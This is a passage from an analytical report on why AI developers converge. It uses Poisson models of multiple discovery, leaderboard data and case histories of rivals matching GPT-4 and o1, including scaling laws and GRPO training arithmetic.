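Simple arithmetic shows how such different rates can all be right. Suppose that many teams might solve a problem in a given period, that each has a small chance, and that no team's success affects another's. Let λ be the expected number of successes. The actual number then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k successes) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

The chance that nobody succeeds is e^(−λ), and the chance that exactly one team does is λe^(−λ). History mostly records the problems that somebody solved, so the useful figure is the share of solved problems that more than one team solved:

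share = (1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ)) ÷ (1 − e^(−λ))

At λ = 0.1, at least one team solves the problem 9.5% of the time and two or more do so 0.47% of the time, so about 5% of solved problems are solved by more than one team. That share rises to 42% at λ = 1 and 84% at λ = 3. Hill and Stein's 2.9% corresponds to a λ of about 0.06, and Potter's 38% to about 0.9.

The same model gives the time between the first success and the second. If λ is 3 for a one-year period, successes arrive four months apart on average, and a second team finishes within three months of the first 53% of the time. If λ is 0.1, the average wait is ten years. At λ = 3, then, developers who never learned from each other would produce an average lag of four months between the leader and its nearest rival.

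λ is the sum of every team's chance of success, so it grows with the number of teams and with the strength of each. Few laboratories may care about an obscure protein. Several rich companies were trying to match GPT-4, and each could expect a larger model to perform better before building it. The technology blogger sriramk, who discussed with researchers at the leading laboratories why their models stay so close together, points to intense competition, a similar pool of ideas, and roughly similar access to money and computing. All of these raise λ. If five developers each have a 60% chance of reaching a target within a year, λ is 3.

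### Where independence fails

The Poisson formula is slightly wrong in that example because it assumes many teams, each with a small chance of success. With exactly five developers and a 60% chance each, 92% of solved problems have more than one solver, compared with the formula's 84%.

A bigger difficulty is that λ varies from problem to problem and from year to year. If every problem has a λ of 0.1, about 5% of the solved ones have more than one solver. But suppose that one problem in 30 has a λ of 3 and nobody can solve the rest. The average λ is still 0.1, yet 84% of the solved problems have more than one solver. In AI, a new generation of chips has this effect because it raises every buyer's chance of success in the same year, while few succeed the year before.

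Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found clustering of this kind. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for influential papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old. They counted a multiple discovery when several papers had displaced the same predecessor. Among 12,564 such papers, large groups of discoverers were far more common than a Poisson distribution predicts. This measure is loose, because two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery. But the pattern also appeared in the Protein Data Bank, where Li and colleagues could identify multiple discoveries by the similarity of the proteins themselves, and in two lists of multiple discoveries compiled by hand by Merton and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton.

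Clancy points out that scientists usually drop a project when they hear that somebody else has already made the discovery, so some races never appear in the record. Frontier AI developers have much less reason to stop, because they can still sell a model that only equals a rival's.

Wars provide some evidence of what happens when scientists lose access to their rivals' work. After 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. According to a study in Clancy's review, the titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike each year until the war ended. Scientists on both sides should have kept working on similar subjects if they could have seen which discoveries came next without reading each other's work. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities.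 Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. In 1990 he found that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems.

These scientists were choosing among thousands of possible topics, whereas AI developers were pursuing a target that everyone could see. Still, the wartime record suggests that researchers in the same field do similar work partly because they stay in contact. When AI laboratories keep their methods secret and still produce similar models, either the target allowed few alternatives or the secrecy was incomplete.

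### The existence-proof effect

Contact between rivals can be as little as the news that something works. The usual comparison is the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run a mile in under four minutes, in 1954, and sriramk counts five more runners who did it in the next two years. Commentators see the same pattern in the reasoning models that followed OpenAI's o1 within months. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the news from the runners' readiness, because anyone who broke the barrier within two years must have been close to it already.

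The reproduction of AlphaFold 2 is better evidence, because Epoch AI has compared what outsiders knew with what they achieved. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, did very well at CASP14, a prediction contest, in late 2020. Outsiders then knew in outline that it took in alignments of related protein sequences, processed them with attention, and produced the structure within a single trained system. They did not know the detailed architecture, the error measures used in training, or the training techniques.

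Seven months later, on 15 July 2021, a small academic team published a program called RoseTTAFold. DeepMind published its full method the same day, too late to help the team. RoseTTAFold's average TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, was 80.3% on the contest's proteins, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold's training took 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half as many as AlphaFold 2's.

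The academics therefore closed most of the gap in seven months with modest computing. But they knew from the outline which designs to try, and they did not close the last ten points without DeepMind's paper. No one knows how long they would have taken if DeepMind had stayed silent.

An existence proof also breaks the Poisson model, because one developer's success raises the rate at which the others succeed. Suppose the field as a whole produces a given advance at a rate of once in two years before anyone succeeds, and the rate for the remaining developers rises to once in four months after the first success. The next developer then arrives four months after the leader on average. An observer who knew only the lag would conclude that the advance had been easy and imminent, when without the leader it might have taken another two years. Short lags in the benchmark records therefore measure how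 fast developers follow, and estimating how fast they would have made the advance independently requires cases in which rivals had no news of each other.

### The leaderboard game

Competition can also push developers toward similar models, as Raman and colleagues show with their game of developers who divide their spending among skills to beat their rivals. A "production function" turns developer i's spending into skill levels θ, and the developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus its costs:

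payoff of i = average over rivals j of [Σ w_k σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)] − cost of i's total spending

The weight w_k is the share of the test devoted to skill k, and the weights add up to 1. As in the benchmark formulas, σ turns a difference into a probability, here the chance of winning. The developers do not have to be chasing an actual leaderboard, as long as they care about being better than their rivals.

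Raman and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of spending plans that no developer would want to change alone. One exists if the returns to extra spending diminish strongly enough. Without diminishing returns, there may be no equilibrium. When users nearly always choose the better model, however small its lead, two equal developers each gain by spending a little more, and a trailing developer gains by overtaking the leader.

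Two developers with the same production function face the same problem, so there is an equilibrium in which they spend the same way and end up with identical skills. If their production functions differ by a small amount ε and the equilibrium is stable, the cosine similarity of their skill profiles falls short of 1 by at most a multiple of ε², so halving the difference cuts that limit to a quarter. Shared chips, software and published methods make production functions alike, and could therefore lead to similar models.

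When a common test gives one skill 65% of the weight, two developers with different technology can develop similar skills while spending all their money on opposite inputs, because each input is its developer's best way to produce that skill. If the test weights the skills equally and each developer is four times as productive as its rival in its own speciality, each can spend only on that speciality, and their skill profiles then have nothing in common.

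Whether laggards catch up in level is a separate matter, and it depends on how much improvement they can still buy. Raman and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a developer that trails by a gap g in some skill improves by at least βg in each round, where

β = pμ ÷ (M + pμ)

Here μ describes how productive a laggard's spending remains relative to the size of its gap, p is the least that an improvement can add to its win rate, and M is the fastest rate at which the cost of extra spending can rise. If pμ = 1 and M = 3, then β = 1/4, and a developer 100 points behind gains at least 25 points in the next round. The leader's gains shrink as its returns diminish, so the gap eventually closes.

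The guarantee does not hold for a developer whose spending hardly improves a skill even though it is far behind, which may be true of a company that cannot buy enough chips. It also depends on each production function staying the same, so a leader that discovers a better method can open a new gap at any time.

### Leaderboard data from 2024 to 2026

Raman and colleagues compared these ideas with LM Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations, from March 2024 to September 2026. They used eight categories that were available throughout, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. To isolate each developer's profile, they took its best model at each date and subtracted that model's overall strength and each category's general difficulty.

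The remaining profiles were no more alike across the whole industry than if the researchers had shuffled the developers at random, though some groups did resemble each other. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong at following instructions. Most advantages came and went, but in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Anthropic, for example, was always relatively weak in the English category. If each quarter's result had been an independent coin flip, fewer than one combination would be expected to stay the same through all ten or so quarters. But the results are not independent, because a model can remain its developer's best for more than one quarter.

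Performance levels converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Some of this would happen even if nobody caught up, because the 10th-best model is likely to be closer to the best when a leaderboard lists more models. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the crowding wasn't only due to the same companies releasing more models. Meanwhile, open-weight models fell further behind on private benchmarks after early 2025. LM Arena's voters may not notice differences that show up on hard technical tasks.

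Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. Raman and colleagues studied 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its best model. For each category, they compared the old model's gap to the best rival with the new model's improvement. They estimated a catch-up coefficient of 0.48, so a gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

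Chance errors in the ratings could account for part of this. If an old model's rating was too low by chance, both its gap and the improvement that follows look too large. Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes randomly into halves, rated the same models on each half, and found that chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.10, which is too small to explain 0.48. A more important qualification is that the calculation compares each developer with its own average in that category. A company that usually trails by 50 points, slips to 80, and recovers to 50 counts as catching up even if it never reaches the leader.

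Raman and colleagues also separated a developer's own weakness from its rivals' strength. After controlling for the quality of a developer's old model, they found that a stronger leading rival did not predict a better new model (coefficient −0.08, standard error 0.12). If followers improved mainly by learning from the leader, one would expect a clearly positive coefficient. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but it fits better with developers fixing their own weak spots.

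The data do not show that leaderboards cause any of this, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, because competition and model development change together and there is no comparison group of developers working without public rankings. A developer may have improved in a weak category through more spending, new staff, a published method or training on a rival's answers, and each would raise the catch-up coefficient in the same way. Category ratings also do not show whether two models make the same mistakes.

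## Case history: matching GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

The leaderboard votes show that developers fixed their weak spots, but not where the improvements came from. Company documents can help explain that because they name some of the papers, chips and software a team used. GPT-4 is a good test case because several developers in three countries reached its level within 16 months, although OpenAI had tried to make that difficult.

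### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text, and then tuned with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the design, model size, hardware, training compute, data set or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was to keep commercial rivals from quickly replicating the company's work.

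Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 67 times the 3.14 × 10^23 that *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists for GPT-3. GPT-4 correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The best earlier language model from another company had scored 70.7%.

### The models that followed

The table lists models that matched or nearly matched GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the compute figures, except for Llama 3.1's, which Meta published.

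| Model (developer) | Date | Months after GPT-4 | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Training hardware and duration |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 9 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and some hardware details |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | 16 January 2024 | 10 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Model size and amount of data |
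| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | 26 February 2024 | 11 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and chip rental price |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 4 March 2024 | 12 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| DeepSeek-V2 (DeepSeek) | May 2024 | 14 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Published details |
| Yi-Large (01.AI) | 13 May 2024 | 14 | No estimate | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 23 July 2024 | 16 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published by Meta |
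| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral AI) | 24 July 2024 | 16 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Cluster details and benchmark scores |

Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports a score of 90.0% on MMLU, higher than GPT-4's. But Google had Gemini Ultra write several answers to each question and choose the most common one. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% when it gave one answer per question, as GPT-4 had in OpenAI's test. Google disclosed that it had trained the model on its own tensor processing units in several data centres, and that the training data included web documents, books, code, images, audio and video. It did not disclose the model's size or the amount of training data.

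The 83.7% figure comes from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which compares the three models. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU, about the same as GPT-4. On HumanEval, a programming test, it scored 85%, clearly ahead of GPT-4's 67% and Gemini Ultra's 74%. Anthropic described its data sources and training software in general terms but did not give the model's size or training compute. AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) dates the announcement to 4 March. The record of leaders on the Epoch index uses 29 February, the date in the model's version name.

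Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) gives no size, data or compute figures. The company ranked Mistral Large second to GPT-4 among models available to outside developers. The Decoder pointed out that this group did not yet include Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* gives the model 120 points, level with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored a few points below the original. Mistral came close to the original GPT-4 in February 2024, but it's debatable whether it matched it.

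Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is far more open. Meta published the weights, the number of parameters (405 billion), the amount of training text, the network design, the chip cluster and a count of hardware failures, but did not list the websites its data came from. A day after Meta's release, Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2. The programmer Simon Willison, in his post *Mistral Large 2*, counted two open-weight models of GPT-4's class in two days.

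Models of GPT-4's level appear to have taken roughly 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but some of this agreement is circular. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, assuming that models with similar scores used similar compute. It estimated Claude 3 Opus's compute this way, so that figure can't be evidence that equal compute produced equal scores. When Epoch AI tried the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times the true figure, because DeepSeek had needed only about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

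### The first Chinese models at this level

Chinese companies claimed to have matched GPT-4 months before independent tests supported those claims. AIFun's *Review of China's AI Development in 2024* reports that Baidu, China's main search company, claimed in October 2023 that its ERNIE 4.0 was equal to GPT-4. Zhipu's GLM-4 followed in January 2024, with at least 90% of GPT-4's scores on tests such as MMLU.

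Researchers at Tsinghua University then tested 14 models. ERNIE and GLM-4 were the best Chinese models, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 were ahead in several abilities, with "obvious gaps" in writing code, Kelly Le reported in the *South China Morning Post*. Zhipu, which developed GLM-4, had grown out of Tsinghua, so the testers had no obvious reason to mark its model down.

Whether a developer appeared to have caught up with GPT-4 also depended on the language of the prompts. HKU Business School's *China-U.S. Competition in Large Language Models* compared 16 models in the first half of 2024. Baidu's ERNIE beat GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, on Chinese prompts but came fifth on English ones.

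In May 2024, a developer's claim and outside measurements both put new models close to or ahead of GPT-4. *AI expert's large model beats OpenAI's GPT-4* (Cheng, 2024) reported that Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, said Yi-Large had passed GPT-4 in reasoning and five other areas. KrASIA reported that Yi-Large ranked second only to GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, an English-language ranking. DeepSeek-V2 came within a point of GPT-4 on the Epoch index the same month.

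By October Lee was claiming a gap of only five months. TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024) reports that 01.AI's next model, Yi-Lightning, had overtaken the May version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4 Turbo, in a public vote. Such votes reward answers that people like, so the five-month gap applies more to chat than to general capability.

### Published methods and the Chinchilla rule

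The method behind GPT-4 was already public in March 2023, and much of what OpenAI withheld was the choices it had made in applying that method. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticizes the GPT-4 report for omitting almost all the details of the architecture, but adds that the report confirmed outsiders' educated guesses.

Google had published the transformer in 2017, and by 2022 OpenAI had described tuning with human feedback in detail. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its predictions become the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic had also released some of its own feedback data. The details OpenAI kept secret about GPT-4's tuning probably mattered little for test scores. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions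 before and after tuning with human feedback, although users clearly preferred it to GPT-3.5.

That leaves pretraining, where the main decision is how to use the compute. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls smoothly, following a power law, as model size, data and compute grow. They advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text.

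DeepMind's researchers revised this advice in March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 small models and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads in training. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can foresee every word. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little text. Training compute is roughly

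C = 6 × N × D

so with C fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. The lowest loss comes where a small shift of compute from one to the other no longer helps. Hoffmann and colleagues located that point by three methods, and all three implied that N and D should each grow roughly as the square root of C. A developer with four times the compute should therefore double both.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², and so

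N = √(C ÷ 120)

GPT-3 was trained on only 1.7 tokens per parameter. To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla beat Gopher on MMLU by more than seven points.

Anyone could put GPT-4's training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP into the formula, which gives about 420 billion parameters and 8.4 trillion tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, which may be quite different, but a rival could plan a sensible run of the same scale without knowing it.

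Google used Hoffmann and colleagues' approach to set the number of training tokens for its largest Gemini models. Meta repeated the experiments on its own data, with runs of up to 10^22 FLOP, and extrapolated the results to a compute budget nearly 4,000 times larger. This gave an estimated optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would have given about 560 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens. Meta also found that the loss varies less around the optimum as the compute budget grows, so getting the balance between parameters and tokens somewhat wrong does little harm to performance.

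The reason the best ratio varies is not fully clear. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the formula, cites later work in which the best ratio depended on data quality, and better text needed fewer tokens per parameter.

Scaling laws also made very expensive training runs less risky. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The method was public, and Meta used a version of it to predict Llama 3's benchmark scores before training it.

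The papers did not cover everything a developer needed to know. Google expected chips that silently compute wrong answers to disturb Gemini's training every week or two, and its engineers built new tools to find them. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faulty GPU memory. Engineers who know how to keep thousands of chips working for weeks take that expertise with them when they change jobs. Several people who wrote the two scaling papers went on to found Anthropic and Mistral, so those companies may have had the know-how from their founders and not needed the papers.

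The evidence that published methods helped developers match GPT-4 is strongest for Meta, which cites the papers and shows how it used them. Google's use of published methods is weaker evidence of learning from outsiders, because Google and DeepMind wrote the transformer and Chinchilla papers themselves. Mistral disclosed nothing that would show whether it relied on published methods.

### Common data, chips, software and contractors

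Web text is the most widely shared input. GPT-3's training data included a large part of Common Crawl, a free, non-profit archive of web pages. According to *From Words to Watts* (2023), the first Llama model was also trained on Common Crawl, as well as on Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. Training data for the GPT-4 generation is less well documented. Google, Anthropic and Meta all report using large amounts of public web text, and Anthropic ran its own crawler, but none of them lists its sources. Their data sets must have overlapped, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

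The developers did not all use the same hardware. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Google trained Gemini Ultra on its own TPUs, so Nvidia's chips were not necessary. Anthropic rented computing power from Amazon and Google but did not name the chips. All three needed a very large number of fast processors at about the same time, and the competing chip designs met that need equally well.

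Software offers the clearest documentary evidence. Anthropic built Claude 3 with free tools from three competitors: PyTorch, which began at Meta; JAX, which began at Google; and Triton, which OpenAI developed from a Harvard research project. For Llama 3, Meta adapted NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanging data between GPUs, and took 100,000 of the model's 128,000 vocabulary entries from tiktoken, which OpenAI had released. Each token covered 3.94 characters of English on average, up from 3.17 for Llama 2, so Llama 3 could process about 24% more text for the same compute.

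The influence of data contractors is harder to trace, and it is not known whether they passed useful knowledge between developers in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic used several outside companies to recruit people to compare its models' answers and try to provoke bad ones, but it did not name the companies. Scale AI, an American data-labelling company, worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta during these years. Google and OpenAI began moving their work elsewhere in June 2025, after Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale, which suggests they thought a shared contractor could expose their plans.

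Shared software and data lowered costs for all developers, including those that never came close to GPT-4. This helps explain why so many companies could try to match it, but not why particular ones succeeded.

### How GPT-3 had spread

GPT-3 allows a rough comparison, because OpenAI had published its size and the amount of training text. In 2022, Ben Cottier traced its spread in case histories for Rethink Priorities. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful replica with weights that outside researchers could obtain, came 23 months after GPT-3.

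The first rivals took nine to 12 months to match GPT-4, and open-weight models of similar ability took 14 to 16. OpenAI was more secretive about GPT-4 than about GPT-3, but its lead was not obviously longer. But other conditions had also changed. When GPT-3 appeared, Google had been paying less attention than OpenAI to scaling up language models. By March 2023, ChatGPT's success had made the value of these models obvious, and rivals were spending far more. Without the secrecy, they might have caught up even sooner.

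The dates in the GPT-3 case also depend on whether a model is counted from when it was finished or when it was made public. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020 but did not publish it for a year, and Rethink Priorities attributes nine months of that to deliberate delay. Counting from publication would make OpenAI's lead look much longer than it was.

Cottier estimated that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, the totals were $49 million and $6 million. GPT-3 had a core team of 25 people, compared with 11 for OPT-175B. Part of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient, and from better public software and methods. The Chinchilla rule was published too late for OPT-175B, but by itself it would have cut the compute for a GPT-3 equivalent by about two-thirds.

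Access to compute was still the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Ideas and data were minor obstacles, since most of the ideas became public and the raw text for GPT-3 cost perhaps $660,000. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 using public methods but had not succeeded by the time of Cottier's study. Cottier was 85% confident that every known model like GPT-3 had come from a company with more than $10 million, or from a partnership with one.

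He also estimated a 70% chance that the leading laboratories would publish less about their language models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 appeared about three months later.

### Developers who fell short

The timeline so far contains mostly successes, partly because of how researchers find models. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP among leading laboratories' releases, top-ranked models on benchmarks and the most popular downloads. This search could easily miss a company that used as much compute but got a poor model, or that abandoned the run. If ten companies had tried to match GPT-4 and five had failed quietly, the timeline would look much the same.

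Several visible cases show that money and public methods were not enough:

- Nvidia, which makes the chips and much of the training software, trained Nemotron-4 340B with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, close to GPT-4's estimated total. In Meta's comparison it solved 41% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while the January 2024 version of GPT-4 solved 65% and Llama 3.1 405B solved 74%. Nemotron's score was about the same as the original GPT-4's on those problems, so Nvidia had roughly reached the level of March 2023 when the leaders had moved on.
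- Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, reported using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 and followed it with a stronger model. It never led the field, and in March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff.
- Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was Germany's best-known entrant. It had the same public papers as Mistral and a head start of four years. It does not appear among the models that Epoch AI places above 10^25 FLOP, and in 2024 it turned from competing on general-purpose models to helping companies and governments use AI.

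Meta's next generation, Llama 4, is the most instructive failure because Meta had already succeeded once. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was well above GPT-4's level but seven months behind the frontier. Meta was still training a larger model, Behemoth, which it did not release that year. Behemoth's training compute was an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Llama 3.1's. For Llama 3, Meta had chosen a plain transformer over a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, because the plain transformer was more stable to train. Llama 4 used mixture-of-experts, which may have contributed to Meta's difficulties, but DeepSeek-V2 had used the same design successfully a year earlier.

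These failures are evidence that money and the published recipe weren't enough to match the frontier on schedule. They don't show which ingredient was missing, because the companies differed in money, staff, management and aims. Google, Anthropic and Meta succeeded, but all three had large clusters, web text, the public papers and experienced staff, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. A success without a given input can show that the input was unnecessary, as Gemini Ultra does for Nvidia's chips, but such cases don't measure how many months each input saved.

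The timing doesn't show whether rivals were reacting to OpenAI, either. Anthropic's training data for Claude 3 ran to August 2023, five months after GPT-4 came out, and the model was released seven months later. Anthropic had time to study GPT-4's behaviour and plan a new run, but it might have built much the same model without GPT-4.

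## Case history: reasoning models, September 2024 to 2025

On 12 September 2024, shortly after Meta and Mistral had caught up with GPT-4, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model that the public could use. OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for strong high-school students. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems, o1-preview 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, 74%. Seven other developers released reasoning models over the next nine months.

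| Model (developer) | First release | Months after o1-preview | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | 0 | Access, with summaries of the reasoning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview (DeepSeek) | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 | Access, with the reasoning visible |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 28 November 2024 | 2.5 | Weights |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 | Test access, with the reasoning visible |
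| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | Weights and a detailed paper |
| Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | Access and a detailed paper, no weights |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 | Access, with part of the reasoning obscured |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | Access, with the reasoning visible |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 6.4 | Test access |
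| Magistral (Mistral AI) | 10 June 2025 | 8.9 | Weights of the smaller version and a detailed paper |

The first two followers were Chinese companies with far less computing power than xAI or Anthropic, which arrived three months later. The number of chips was therefore not the main thing holding developers back.

The dates mark each developer's first reasoning model, and some of these models were well behind o1. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, released 11 weeks after o1-preview, solved 50% of the AIME school mathematics problems, slightly more than o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, it scored 55% against o1-preview's 73%.

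### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, attributed the model's ability to a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" that taught it to use its chain of thought productively. Two graphs showed AIME accuracy rising steadily with more computing in training and with more time spent on each answer, but didn't give the amounts of either. OpenAI also published several complete chains of thought from o1-preview on difficult problems. It said the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first one failed.

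OpenAI did not disclose o1's base model, training questions, reward calculation, algorithm or training compute. Ordinary users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI said it hid the full reasoning so that it could monitor the model's unaltered thoughts for signs of manipulation without showing them to the public, and it also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers who used o1 through the programming interface paid for the reasoning text but could not read it.

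Hiding the chains of thought stopped rivals from collecting them in bulk as training data. But rivals still learned from the announcement that reasoning models were possible and which general approach had worked, as outsiders had learned the general approach from the outline of AlphaFold 2 in 2020. The published examples also showed them what the result should look like.

The outline still left room for mistakes. Sequoia Capital's introduction to an interview, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, describes combining language models with "AlphaGo-style" reinforcement learning as a long-standing goal of many laboratories. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used tree search: it explored many possible continuations of a game and scored the positions they led to. Some outsiders tried to reproduce o1 with tree search. Mulberry, a December 2024 model intended to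 have "o1-like" reasoning, learned from examples its developers had found by tree search. DeepSeek also tried tree search but abandoned it.

### How a model learns to reason

The method that DeepSeek and Moonshot published needs a base model and a large set of questions whose answers a program can check. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own chain of reasoning. Chance plays a part in the choice of words, so the answers differ.
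2. A program checks each one. For mathematics it compares the final result with the known solution, and for programming it runs the code on test cases.
3. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that question.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the better answers become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

Nobody tells the model how to reason, but if checking its work leads to more correct answers, chains that include checking receive higher rewards, and the model checks more often.

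*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the purest version, an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, its general-purpose model of December 2024, and skipped the usual stage of training on human-written examples. In each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps its AIME score had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The use of "wait" jumped after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as an "aha moment", but it had doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and it reports that performance and answer length both jumped at that step. The higher limit may account for part of the change.

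R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples in a readable style, a reward for staying in one language, and training for ordinary conversation. R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. Its competitive programming rating was 2029, against 2061 for o1. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, R1 scored 30% and o1 scored 47%. DeepSeek took o1's results from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after R1's training, R1 averaged 11.3 of 15 problems and o1 averaged 12.

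### The core of GRPO

DeepSeek's training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It calculates an "advantage" for each answer, which says how much better the answer did than the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and 4 are correct. Each correct answer earns 1 and each wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm therefore pushes each correct answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from the question. For this reason *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which applies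 a variant of GRPO, discards such groups.

The algorithm then changes the weights to maximise, on average over the answers,

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × drift

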